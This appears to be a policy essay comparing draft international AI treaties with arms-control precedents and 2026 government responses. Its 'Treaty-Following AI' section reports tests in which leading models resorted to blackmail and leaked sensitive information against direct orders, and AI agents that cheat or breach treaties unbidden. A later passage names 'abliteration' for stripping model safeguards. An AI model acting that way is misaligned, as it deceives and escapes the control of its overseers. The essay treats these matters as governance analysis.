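The ban treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make such weapons less acceptable, but it has not obliged any state to give up a warhead. The 2023 draft sets a lower bar for taking effect, so it could more easily end up binding only states that have nothing it would prohibit.

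### Test limits and missile inspections

Scher and colleagues compare their training limit to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap hindered the development of larger warheads. The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, an allowance that the MIRI agreement does not include.

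The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side could detect the other's explosions from abroad by their seismic waves, but estimates of their size could be wrong by a factor of two. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on measurements at the test sites. Training runs produce no seismic waves, so inspectors checking a compute limit would need access from the start. A compute limit also differs from an explosive limit because 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year, while a 150-kiloton explosion does as much damage now as it did in 1974.

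The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories around the clock, and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. They did not need to search the factory floor, because a missile would not fit in a smaller vehicle. Three servers with eight H100s each would fit in a van, and a company could break an AI treaty without moving them. Scher and colleagues therefore want cameras and inspectors inside data centres. The IAEA is a better precedent, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

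The INF inspections lasted only 13 years, although the ban had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. The MIRI agreement's inspections, by contrast, last as long as its ban.

START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, is the model for MIRI's chip registers. The two sides exchanged the locations of their weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. They also shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. Each side could already pick up many of these signals from a distance, so the exchange helped it interpret what it had recorded. AI differs in two ways: a developer's records would often be the only data on a training run, and most AI chips belong to private companies rather than to governments, which owned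 the missiles they counted.

### Who can stop a challenge inspection

MIRI took challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed the default for whether they go ahead. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any party demand an inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, which they may do only if they consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. The requesting and inspected states cannot vote.

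| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 31 of 41 Council members to stop an inspection | The United States and China must both approve it |
| If the Council cannot agree | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Vote for the inspected state | No | Yes, if it is the United States or China |
| Inspectors | From a list that the Director-General draws up | Both states must accept them |
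| Access to the site | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | Within 24 hours of the Council's call |
| Findings | Go to all parties | Go to the Council |

*Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the convention's rules on choosing inspectors. MIRI's version improves on the convention only in speed. Even the MIRI book draft, which gives no single country a veto, requires a majority to approve each inspection. Restoring the convention's rule would require a larger Council.

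The stronger rule has never had a real test. No party had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) from the OPCW, which implements the convention. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting an inspection. A government that makes a request has to reveal some of its intelligence, and if inspectors find nothing, a cheating country can claim innocence.

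States have asked the OPCW for less confrontational missions instead of challenge inspections, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. These missions were not enough in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war, and argues for a challenge inspection as an alternative to the air strikes of April 2018. Masterson (2021), then at the Arms Control Association, a US group, urged states to set a precedent by using the procedure.

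The Assad government fell in December 2024, and Syria's new government has cooperated with the OPCW. In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 undeclared sites may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons work, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Some of the new information came from insiders. The OPCW (2026) describes a visit to undeclared items that the former government's chemical weapons experts had disclosed to it in August 2025. This supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers, but these experts came forward only after the government fell.

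The OPCW's preparations also raise doubts about MIRI's 24-hour deadline. By May 2025, 51 parties had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. The MIRI agreement could require states to make such arrangements before they receive any AI chips.

Routine inspections have a much better record. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that parties declared. Armies had other weapons to replace them, and inspectors could count shells, measure tanks and take samples, which can reveal chemical traces even after a clean-up. Inspectors under an AI treaty could count chips in much the same way, but a company can erase the records of a training run, and governments may see no substitute for the most capable AI.

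### The Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries to 1996.

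The parties to the Montreal Protocol can quickly change the limits on a chemical it already covers, because such a change is an adjustment rather than an amendment. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after official notice, without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

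Few AI proposals make much use of the Montreal Protocol. Villalobos and Maas cite it for how quickly it followed its framework convention. Scher and colleagues mention it as an example of a treaty that led to changes in national law, since the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to implement it.

None of the three full drafts contains an equivalent adjustment clause. The MIRI agreement also allows new limits without ratification, but only the United States and China vote on them. The book draft comes closer because a conference of all parties can revise its annexes on the Council's recommendation. However, its training limits are in Article IV, which the conference cannot revise this way. Moving them to an annex would bring the draft much closer to the Montreal model. The 2023 draft leaves adjustments to its future agency.

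The protocol also restricts trade with non-parties. Parties first had to stop importing CFCs from them. Later, parties also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. This gave countries that wanted to keep trading a strong reason to join, and eventually every UN member did. MIRI's rule against selling chips to non-parties works similarly, although Scher and colleagues base it on nuclear, chemical and Cold War export controls.

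MIRI's rule lacks a useful exception found in the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's parties may allow trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the limits and it has submitted data to prove this. A similar clause in the MIRI agreement would help Taiwan, which could then admit inspectors and keep its chip industry without joining as a state.

The Montreal Protocol had other advantages. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and they could profit from selling substitutes. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Scientists could check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced the rise largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

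AI chips come from few companies, as CFCs did, but air samples cannot reveal a training run. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, and existing models and specialised systems could similarly replace more advanced AI for many ordinary uses. They would be poor substitutes if a government wanted superintelligence to get ahead of its rivals, because that lead disappears if every country accepts the same limit.

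## What legal scholars and other critics say of the drafts

Legal scholars have written much about whether states need an AI treaty but little about the drafts. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024), for example, weighs several possible AI institutions without assessing any draft, although the 2023 compute-cap draft was already public. Critics who respond to a particular text mostly write on AI safety forums, usually about MIRI's work, and they tend to criticize its strategy rather than its clauses. The scarcity of detailed legal review may help explain why the MIRI agreement, though carefully argued, has no clause on entry into force.

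### Whether existing law is enough

One argument against negotiating a treaty is that international law already applies to AI. *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, an essay on the online law and security forum Just Security, points out that most international rules do not depend on any particular technology. The International Court of Justice has held that the ban on force and the law of armed conflict cover all kinds of weapons. A government that used AI to interfere in another country's election could break the rule against intervention without any AI treaty. The essay therefore recommends that states first work out what existing rules require of them and where the gaps are. It also warns that states might weaken existing standards to reach a compromise. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes a school of thought that considers AI adequately regulated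 already.

This argument assumes that existing rules forbid whatever causes the harm. That is largely true of the abuses covered by the Munich draft, whose own supporters describe it as extending existing human rights to AI. It is much less true of training, since no general rule of international law limits the size of a model that a company may train. The closest rule is the duty of due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. Kenya might argue that the United States breaches this duty by letting a company build superintelligence. It would have to prove that the harm was foreseeable and then find a court that could hear the case, since neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction. The argument from existing law is therefore a reasonable objection to the Munich draft and *The A.I. Accords*,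 but a weak objection to the compute limits.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Both teach at Yale Law School, and Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser from 2009 to 2013.

Such efforts can include more than treaties. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Koh and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which publishes statements on how international law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 leading lawyers signed each statement, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, and the group plans to address AI too. Koh said the lawyers went ahead on their own because the official talks had stalled. A similar statement could clarify when a state is responsible for AI that its companies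 build, but it could not create a compute limit or a right to inspect data centres, because these statements restate existing law, which contains neither.

Koh and Walton assume that the warnings deserve to be believed. Roberts and colleagues were more suspicious in 2024, accusing big technology companies of drawing attention away from the harm their products already do and towards more speculative dangers. A company head has a less obvious motive for requesting limits on the company's main product, although strict rules can burden smaller rivals more. If the warnings are sincere, they support action on advanced AI in general rather than any particular draft.

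### One treaty or several narrow ones

Dalton (2026), in *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (UC Davis Journal of International Law and Policy), asks whether treaties suit something as potentially ubiquitous as AI. The essay compares AI with earlier technologies to identify the kinds of problem that states would have to solve together. Political scientists usually distinguish coordination problems from cooperation problems. In a coordination problem, such as agreeing on a common label for AI-generated images, everyone gains from a shared rule and nobody gains much by breaking it. In a cooperation problem, such as limiting weapons, each state may gain by cheating while the others comply, so the rule needs inspections or penalties.

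Dalton recommends a targeted regime for each problem, starting with armed conflict and autonomous weapons in particular. Governments have less to disagree about when they negotiate over a single problem. Chang, in *Taming the Terminator*, also expects more from targeted measures on military AI than from comprehensive regulation. *Global Minds, Local Governance*, an essay on the Illinois Law Review's website, takes the opposite view. It describes the present patchwork of rules as inadequate and proposes a multi-tiered framework, with international cooperation on core issues and room for national differences.

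Dalton's argument is strongest against the broadest proposals, such as CIGI's convention with nine possible protocols and New York University's roadmap with six annexes. It hardly applies to the 2023 compute-cap draft, since a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is about as discrete as an AI rule can be. How far it applies to the MIRI agreement is less clear, because the agreement has a single aim but regulates chip sales, factories, university research and publishing to achieve it. One forum contributor makes the related point that people will accept a worldwide body to solve an urgent problem only if its mandate is extremely narrow.

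MIRI could reply that a narrower agreement would leave an obvious way around the ban. A narrow subject also does not guarantee that states will agree. They began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014 and still had no treaty on them ten years later.

### Whether a central agency could work

Roberts and colleagues divide the obstacles to global AI governance into two groups. First-order problems arise because no authority stands above states, so each must worry about what the others intend. AI makes this worse because governments see it as a source of military and economic advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said American export controls on chips were harming prospects for cooperation.

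International institutions also create problems of their own. They now have more members and overlapping mandates, and they face harder problems. For example, at least four organisations write technical standards for AI, so a company can choose whichever suits it.

Roberts and colleagues conclude that an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA would probably fail. States disagree about what counts as harm from AI, and the agency would need unprecedented access to private companies. A fixed mandate could soon be out of date. The IAEA also benefited from a consensus that nuclear weapons threatened human existence, and they see no similar consensus about AI.

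Another of their reasons, that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology, is less convincing because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, a bottleneck the MIRI texts rely on. Roberts and colleagues themselves write that the ability to develop AI is highly concentrated, and that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. The drafts also avoid part of the dispute about harm by regulating the amount of computation. The lack of consensus is a more serious objection, and a better definition would not remove it.

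Roberts and colleagues propose strengthening existing organisations and getting them to work together, with the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, temporarily supplying expert guidance. Their model is climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when the focus shifted from a single central agreement to action by many governments, cities and companies. They acknowledge that voluntary commitments on AI have a poor record so far. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement it.

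Gradual progress makes sense for climate change, where every tonne of emissions avoided helps a little, but it would not help much if one state trained a catastrophic model while the rest complied. The objection to a central agency applies to both MIRI texts, CIGI's safety protocol and the agency promised in the 2023 draft. It largely does not apply to the conditional treaty, which relies on existing national safety institutes.

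Jianyun Huang defends a central organisation in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on an international law blog. Huang starts from China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization and compares four models for it:

| Model | Example | What Huang would borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation of states | IAEA | Binding duties and inspections, added through protocols |
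| Technical body | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Expert committees that write standards |
| Civil society | Future of Life Institute | An advisory council with affected communities and developers |
| Joint project | CERN | Shared computing power and a facility for testing frontier models |

Huang prefers an organisation of states with elements of the other three, because only a treaty can create binding duties. Unlike the MIRI agreement, this organisation would give every state an equal voice in its main assembly.

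A rule from the aviation example would improve the 2023 draft. Countries may depart from ICAO's standards, but they must notify ICAO of any differences. If a state had to report which of the draft's example safeguards its regulators left out, other parties would at least know whose rules were lenient.

Huang would limit the organisation to civilian AI and leave military uses to other treaties. The organisation would be easier to establish, but a government could escape its rules by moving a training project to the defence ministry. The full drafts cover military projects for this reason, and so face a harder political problem. According to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, history offers no clear case in which major powers held back work on a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it.

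That finding counts against every draft that stops military AI development, though much less against the Munich draft. Its premise is that governments see superintelligence as a useful weapon. MIRI would reply that a superintelligence nobody can control is useless to its owner, so a government that understood the danger would lose nothing by forgoing it. This would not persuade a government that expected to control it. The same work considers an international monopoly on advanced AI as an alternative, which is close to what TAISC and MAGIC propose.

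Even a well-designed treaty may have to wait until governments have a political incentive to sign it. Leicht notes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the naval arms race continued for years after the First World War, despite its cost. It paused only with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht fears that incentives may never similarly favor a treaty meant to prevent a danger before it appears. This concern applies to every draft on advanced AI, though least to the conditional treaty, which would let development continue until auditors found a danger. Drafters can answer that the opportunity may be brief, and that governments will use it better if a text is ready.

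### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Forum critics of MIRI's approach are often as worried about superintelligence as MIRI is. One compares a plea for a global treaty to asking a homeowners' association to condemn a war between drug cartels. The critic thinks that only something like a world government, or a relentless hunt for everyone who knows how to build AI, would match the danger, and that even these would probably fail.

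This criticism rests on the premise that a ban needs an authority above the states it binds, but arms control has never had one. Defenders of MIRI's plan reply that it needs only a few powerful countries to agree and to act against anyone who builds an unmonitored data centre, which is unlikely but far easier than founding a world government. The criticism is more damaging to the 2023 draft, which has no penalties of its own.

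A second critic argues that international law cannot prevent extinction because powerful states ignore it when their interests are at stake. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded anyway. North Korea joined the NPT and later built a bomb. Other contributors reply that 21 years passed between North Korea's joining and its first test, so the treaty may have slowed even a determined government. The assurances to Ukraine are also a poor guide to a treaty with inspections, because they provided for no inspectors or penalties.

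The same critic thinks a flawed treaty could be worse than none, because the most careful companies would stop while authoritarian governments carried on in secret. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme from 1975 to the early 1990s in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western intelligence missed it for most of that time. The convention has no inspectors, so the example is a strong argument against the 2023 draft, which would also start without any. It is a weaker argument against the MIRI texts, although the Chinese and American vetoes on challenge inspections would make a secret programme easier to protect.

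Enforcement also depends on what governments expect to gain by cheating. During the Cold War, both superpowers expected a nuclear war to ruin them, but many people believe that the first country to build superintelligence would win. The critic thinks this belief is probably wrong, but that governments will act on what they believe.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose a government gives a mutual halt a value of 0, winning the race +10 and a catastrophe −100. If its rival stops and it secretly continues, its expected result is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. This is better than a mutual halt only if *p* is below about 9%, so a government that puts the risk at 20% would do better to stop, while one that puts it at 2% would do better to cheat. The values are arbitrary, and different ones would change the 9% threshold. Inspections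 would also make cheating less attractive, since a rival that discovered the project could resume its own.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that independent auditors could verify limits on frontier development. Verification matters as much as the case for restraint, because a government that wants a mutual halt will still refuse to stop alone. Neither claim helps if leaders think the risk is small. One critic sees little hope of a scientific consensus that the risk is large, and compares the debate to the early years of climate science. One reply is that a treaty requires political agreement rather than scientific consensus, and national security officials may react to a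 possible catastrophe differently from computer scientists. Disagreement about the size of the risk affects all the drafts that limit advanced AI.

The critic also doubts that controlling AI chips would be enough, because a country such as Russia could train models on tens of thousands of scattered ordinary servers. If each server performed 5 trillion operations a second, 20,000 of them would equal about 100 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would need nearly ten months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even if slow connections between sites caused no delay. They would need about 400 years to match the training of Grok 4. Ordinary servers could therefore be used to exceed a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, particularly as training methods improve, but not one set near today's largest training runs. MIRI's rules on chips would probably not cover these servers, but its training ban would.

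Mary Robinson, who also signed the red lines call, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, are more hopeful. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they write that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Their examples show that international rules can reduce a danger without a world government. But those rules have survived some failures, including new nuclear powers and a pandemic, whereas MIRI's ban would have to succeed every time.

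### Whether the terms must be clear first

Some sceptics object that nobody knows what an AI treaty would say. A forum contributor, citing the history of treaties, considers this a poor objection because governments usually settle the terms while they negotiate. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union answered with a different plan. Both wanted to prevent nuclear war but could not agree on a method. Over the following decades, governments concluded separate treaties on testing, proliferation and the size of arsenals.

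On this view, negotiators need a shared goal at the start. The recent pandemic treaty lacked one. Governments agreed in 2021 that they wanted a binding text, but some cared most about sharing vaccines and others about supply chains or health funding. The resulting treaty imposes few firm duties and leaves each country in control of its own health policy. Another contributor makes the same point about trade agreements, where each side learns the other's limits only by bargaining. It is therefore too early to say that China or the United States would never sign, since either might accept an unwelcome clause in exchange for something else.

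This is a good answer to people who want every detail settled before talks begin. But it assumes that the main powers want to prevent the same thing, which is not yet true of AI. The method is also slow. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came 17 years after the American plan.

The contributor expects MIRI's text to have little influence on a real treaty, because states rarely accept a complete solution written before negotiations began. The same reasoning would apply equally to the 2023 draft, but much less to the CIGI proposal, which leaves the details to governments. Still, a full text can be useful even if no state adopts it. A diplomat who read the MIRI agreement would learn that a duty to share all information with two governments can expose whistleblowers, and could avoid that mistake.

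### Treaty-following AI

Some researchers hope that AI could make states' promises more believable. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The idea adapts an earlier proposal for AI agents that follow national law.

Suppose a defence ministry tells an AI agent to set up a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An ordinary agent might do it, but a treaty-following agent would check the order against the treaty's text, find that the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and refuse. It would still carry out the ministry's lawful orders.

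The proposal addresses a problem the drafts barely consider. Secret projects have always needed people, and people sometimes object, leak documents or fear prosecution. An AI agent loyal only to its government would do none of these things. It might even break a treaty without an order because it expects its government to benefit, and other countries could not tell whether anyone had ordered the violation. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

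The article names three weaknesses of AI agreements that such agents could address. The table applies them to the drafts.

| Weakness | Example in the drafts | How the agents could help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusive monitoring | MIRI's inspectors may enter military data centres | They would refuse banned work, so inspectors could see less of the site's other activities | Inspectors would have to confirm which agents the site uses |
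| Promises of benefits that nobody can enforce | The 2023 draft's duty to collaborate | They could keep delivering promised computing time after a government changed its mind | The government could replace the agents |
| Loopholes | A developer divides one large project into several legal training runs | They could refuse to plan a division meant to evade the limit | Agents in different countries could interpret the clause differently |

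An AI agent would have difficulty interpreting the present texts. If it followed the MIRI agreement, for example, it would have to choose between the conflicting duties on whistleblowers in Article X. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or that states could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. States would also need to accept legal responsibility for what their agents do, because otherwise a government could blame the software for a breach.

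The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves private companies for later, although companies do most of the training that the drafts restrict. A government determined to cheat could also use an open model without the safeguard. Inspectors would then have to search for hidden computers, much as they would under the MIRI agreement.

The agents would also have to be reliable. *Treaty-Following AI* reports tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. It presents the framework as promising only if developers can solve such problems. MIRI doubts that anyone can yet control very advanced AI, so it could not rely on a superintelligence to obey the treaty. More modestly, agents built from today's models might help carry out any draft whose rules are clear enough, but they would first need the kind of outside testing that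 the conditional treaty requires.

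## How governments have responded

No government appears to have cited, tabled or rejected any of the published drafts. The main declarations that governments signed in autumn 2026 cover some of the same subjects, such as testing, verification and new institutions, but do not mention the drafts. Judging how states might react to the drafts therefore means comparing the clauses with positions that governments took for other reasons.

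### The UN General Assembly of September 2026

AI was a main subject of the General Assembly's opening week. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre. Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

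Singapore came closest to proposing a treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wanted states to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also thought the world might need a new institution to set common technical standards, and gave the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA as examples. Of the two, only the IAEA carries out inspections, so Singapore left open whether anyone would check compliance.

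Balakrishnan said it was "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money companies stand to make. His view counts against the MIRI agreement and fits the CIGI proposal much better. But he did not argue that a halt would be impossible to verify, and the motives he cited could change after a serious accident.

President Erdoğan of Turkey called for a common international legal framework for AI. Garekar's account gives no further detail, and the phrase could describe almost any of the drafts.

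### The Finnish–Norwegian declaration

Finland and Norway launched a declaration on 21 September with 18 other countries and the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

Garekar describes the declaration as a call for binding government oversight, but the text is weaker than that. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders make three requests:

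- Companies should develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation".
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

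The word "mandatory" appears in the request to companies, so it is unclear who would make the tests compulsory. The word "binding" does not appear, and the leaders do not ask for a ban, a compute limit or a pause.

If a company trained a model that crossed one of these thresholds by showing that it could design a dangerous virus, the declaration's plan would have the new institution call a meeting of states. The conditional treaty would require the company's government to stop the work if its safety institute found the risk unacceptable. Under the MIRI agreement, the company would probably have broken the law already by exceeding the training limit.

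If tests are required only before public deployment, a company could also train a dangerous model and use it privately for months. Most of the drafts try to close this gap, and the conditional treaty requires some evaluations during development for this reason.

### The Paris Declaration

A second declaration, signed in Paris on 9 November, partly fills that gap. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments include France, Japan and Britain, which were not among the first signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian text, but not the United States or China. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta.

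The developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". The 2023 compute-cap draft requires similar emergency plans, but from states. The Paris text does not specify who decides when a company must use its shutdown mechanism.

Other commitments also overlap with the drafts. Developers are to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and independent evaluators are to check that they do. As in the 2023 draft, a government could set lenient standards. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, but not the asylum that the MIRI agreement offers. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. This could help the safety institutes in the conditional treaty trust each other's results, but only if the United States and China took part.

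The signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's safeguards. They want to address it without losing the benefits of open models, but do not say how.

In the declaration, the companies accepted a shutdown duty that covers training. This is useful evidence for a treaty drafter, although the declaration is not a treaty and companies cannot normally become parties to one. Objections to a similar treaty clause would therefore probably concern who may order a shutdown rather than the duty itself.

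### The United States and China

President Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He described AI as a race in which the United States was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. Earlier that month, the United States had hosted a G20 meeting on technology policy. According to the news site Forkast, all the members endorsed the resulting Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI.

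Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey are G20 members, yet three weeks later they signed the call to explore an international institution. The two positions are compatible if the institution only sets standards for existing national regulators to apply. They would be hard to reconcile if it could license some developers itself, as CIGI's Agency could.

Despite Trump's opposition to international control, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI during President Xi Jinping's state visit the same week. They also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The next round of the dialogue will be in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

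The incident channel is the closest the two countries have come to a clause in any of the drafts. It resembles the hotline in the 2023 draft, but neither government's announcement defines an incident. If an American company lost control of a model for an hour and then regained it, the United States might decide it had nothing to report. The dialogue is also only for exchanging views, so its delegates have no stated mandate to negotiate limits.

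*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the Chinese State Council called an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. An American official who read "parties shall not develop superintelligence" in that sense would think the treaty banned all AI development, so negotiators would need to define the term in the first article or choose another.

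China has called for a new institution more directly than any other large power. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. China presents it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to AI. The proposal is therefore closer to CIGI's protocols on benefits than to the MIRI agreement, and contains no limit on training.

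The United States and China disagree on the form of an agreement as well as its content. The United States has accepted talks with China alone, which is how the MIRI agreement would begin, while China wants a body open to many countries. A halt would be difficult for both. Balakrishnan, a Singaporean minister, said that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again". This is his interpretation, not Chinese policy, but it points to a difficulty for the MIRI agreement. Because existing models would stay in use, the country with the best ones when the halt began would keep much of its lead. If the United States is ahead, as Trump says, China might regard the halt as another unequal treaty, despite having an equal vote on the Council.

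### The Sanders–Casar bill

Some members of the US Congress want the opposite of Trump's policy. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States and pause the development of the most advanced AI.

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first covers AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, which is close to the 2023 draft's definition. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is close to MIRI's definition but broader, because it would include an AI that took control without killing everyone. There is no evidence that the sponsors copied either text, but the bill shows how a drafter could combine the two definitions.

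*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, used looser wording that covered AI merely matching people across a broad range of tasks, which might include today's leading models. It also gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity. A treaty would need a more neutral example, since China would be unlikely to agree to define the danger by its effect on the U.S. government.

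The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the full drafts. An American company's model trained with as many operations as South Korea's A.X K2, for example, would not be covered. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Some offences would carry up to 20 years in prison, whereas the MIRI agreement leaves criminal penalties to each party.

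The bill is brief on international agreements. According to its sponsors' summary, it would make it US policy to pursue agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work on this with the State Department, according to Roll Call. The published summaries do not describe inspections, voting rules or the terms such an agreement should contain. A president who opposed a treaty could claim to have followed the policy after a few unsuccessful meetings.

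The bill would also require American companies to pause before any agreement existed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an agreement. They have a point if Chinese companies would soon catch up, as Scher and colleagues expect. A pause could give American negotiators something to offer, but it would work better if the law let the government lift it when China refused to reciprocate. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a more modest goal than a worldwide ban.

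The bill is not government policy. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it "faces long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Britain's plan for the G20

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports. He wants international agreement on four guardrails:

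1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails match parts of the conditional treaty and both declarations. None of the four includes a limit on training or a power to order a pause, and Burnham's office did not describe the compact as a treaty. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Under the conditional treaty, such help could give more influence to states without their own institute.

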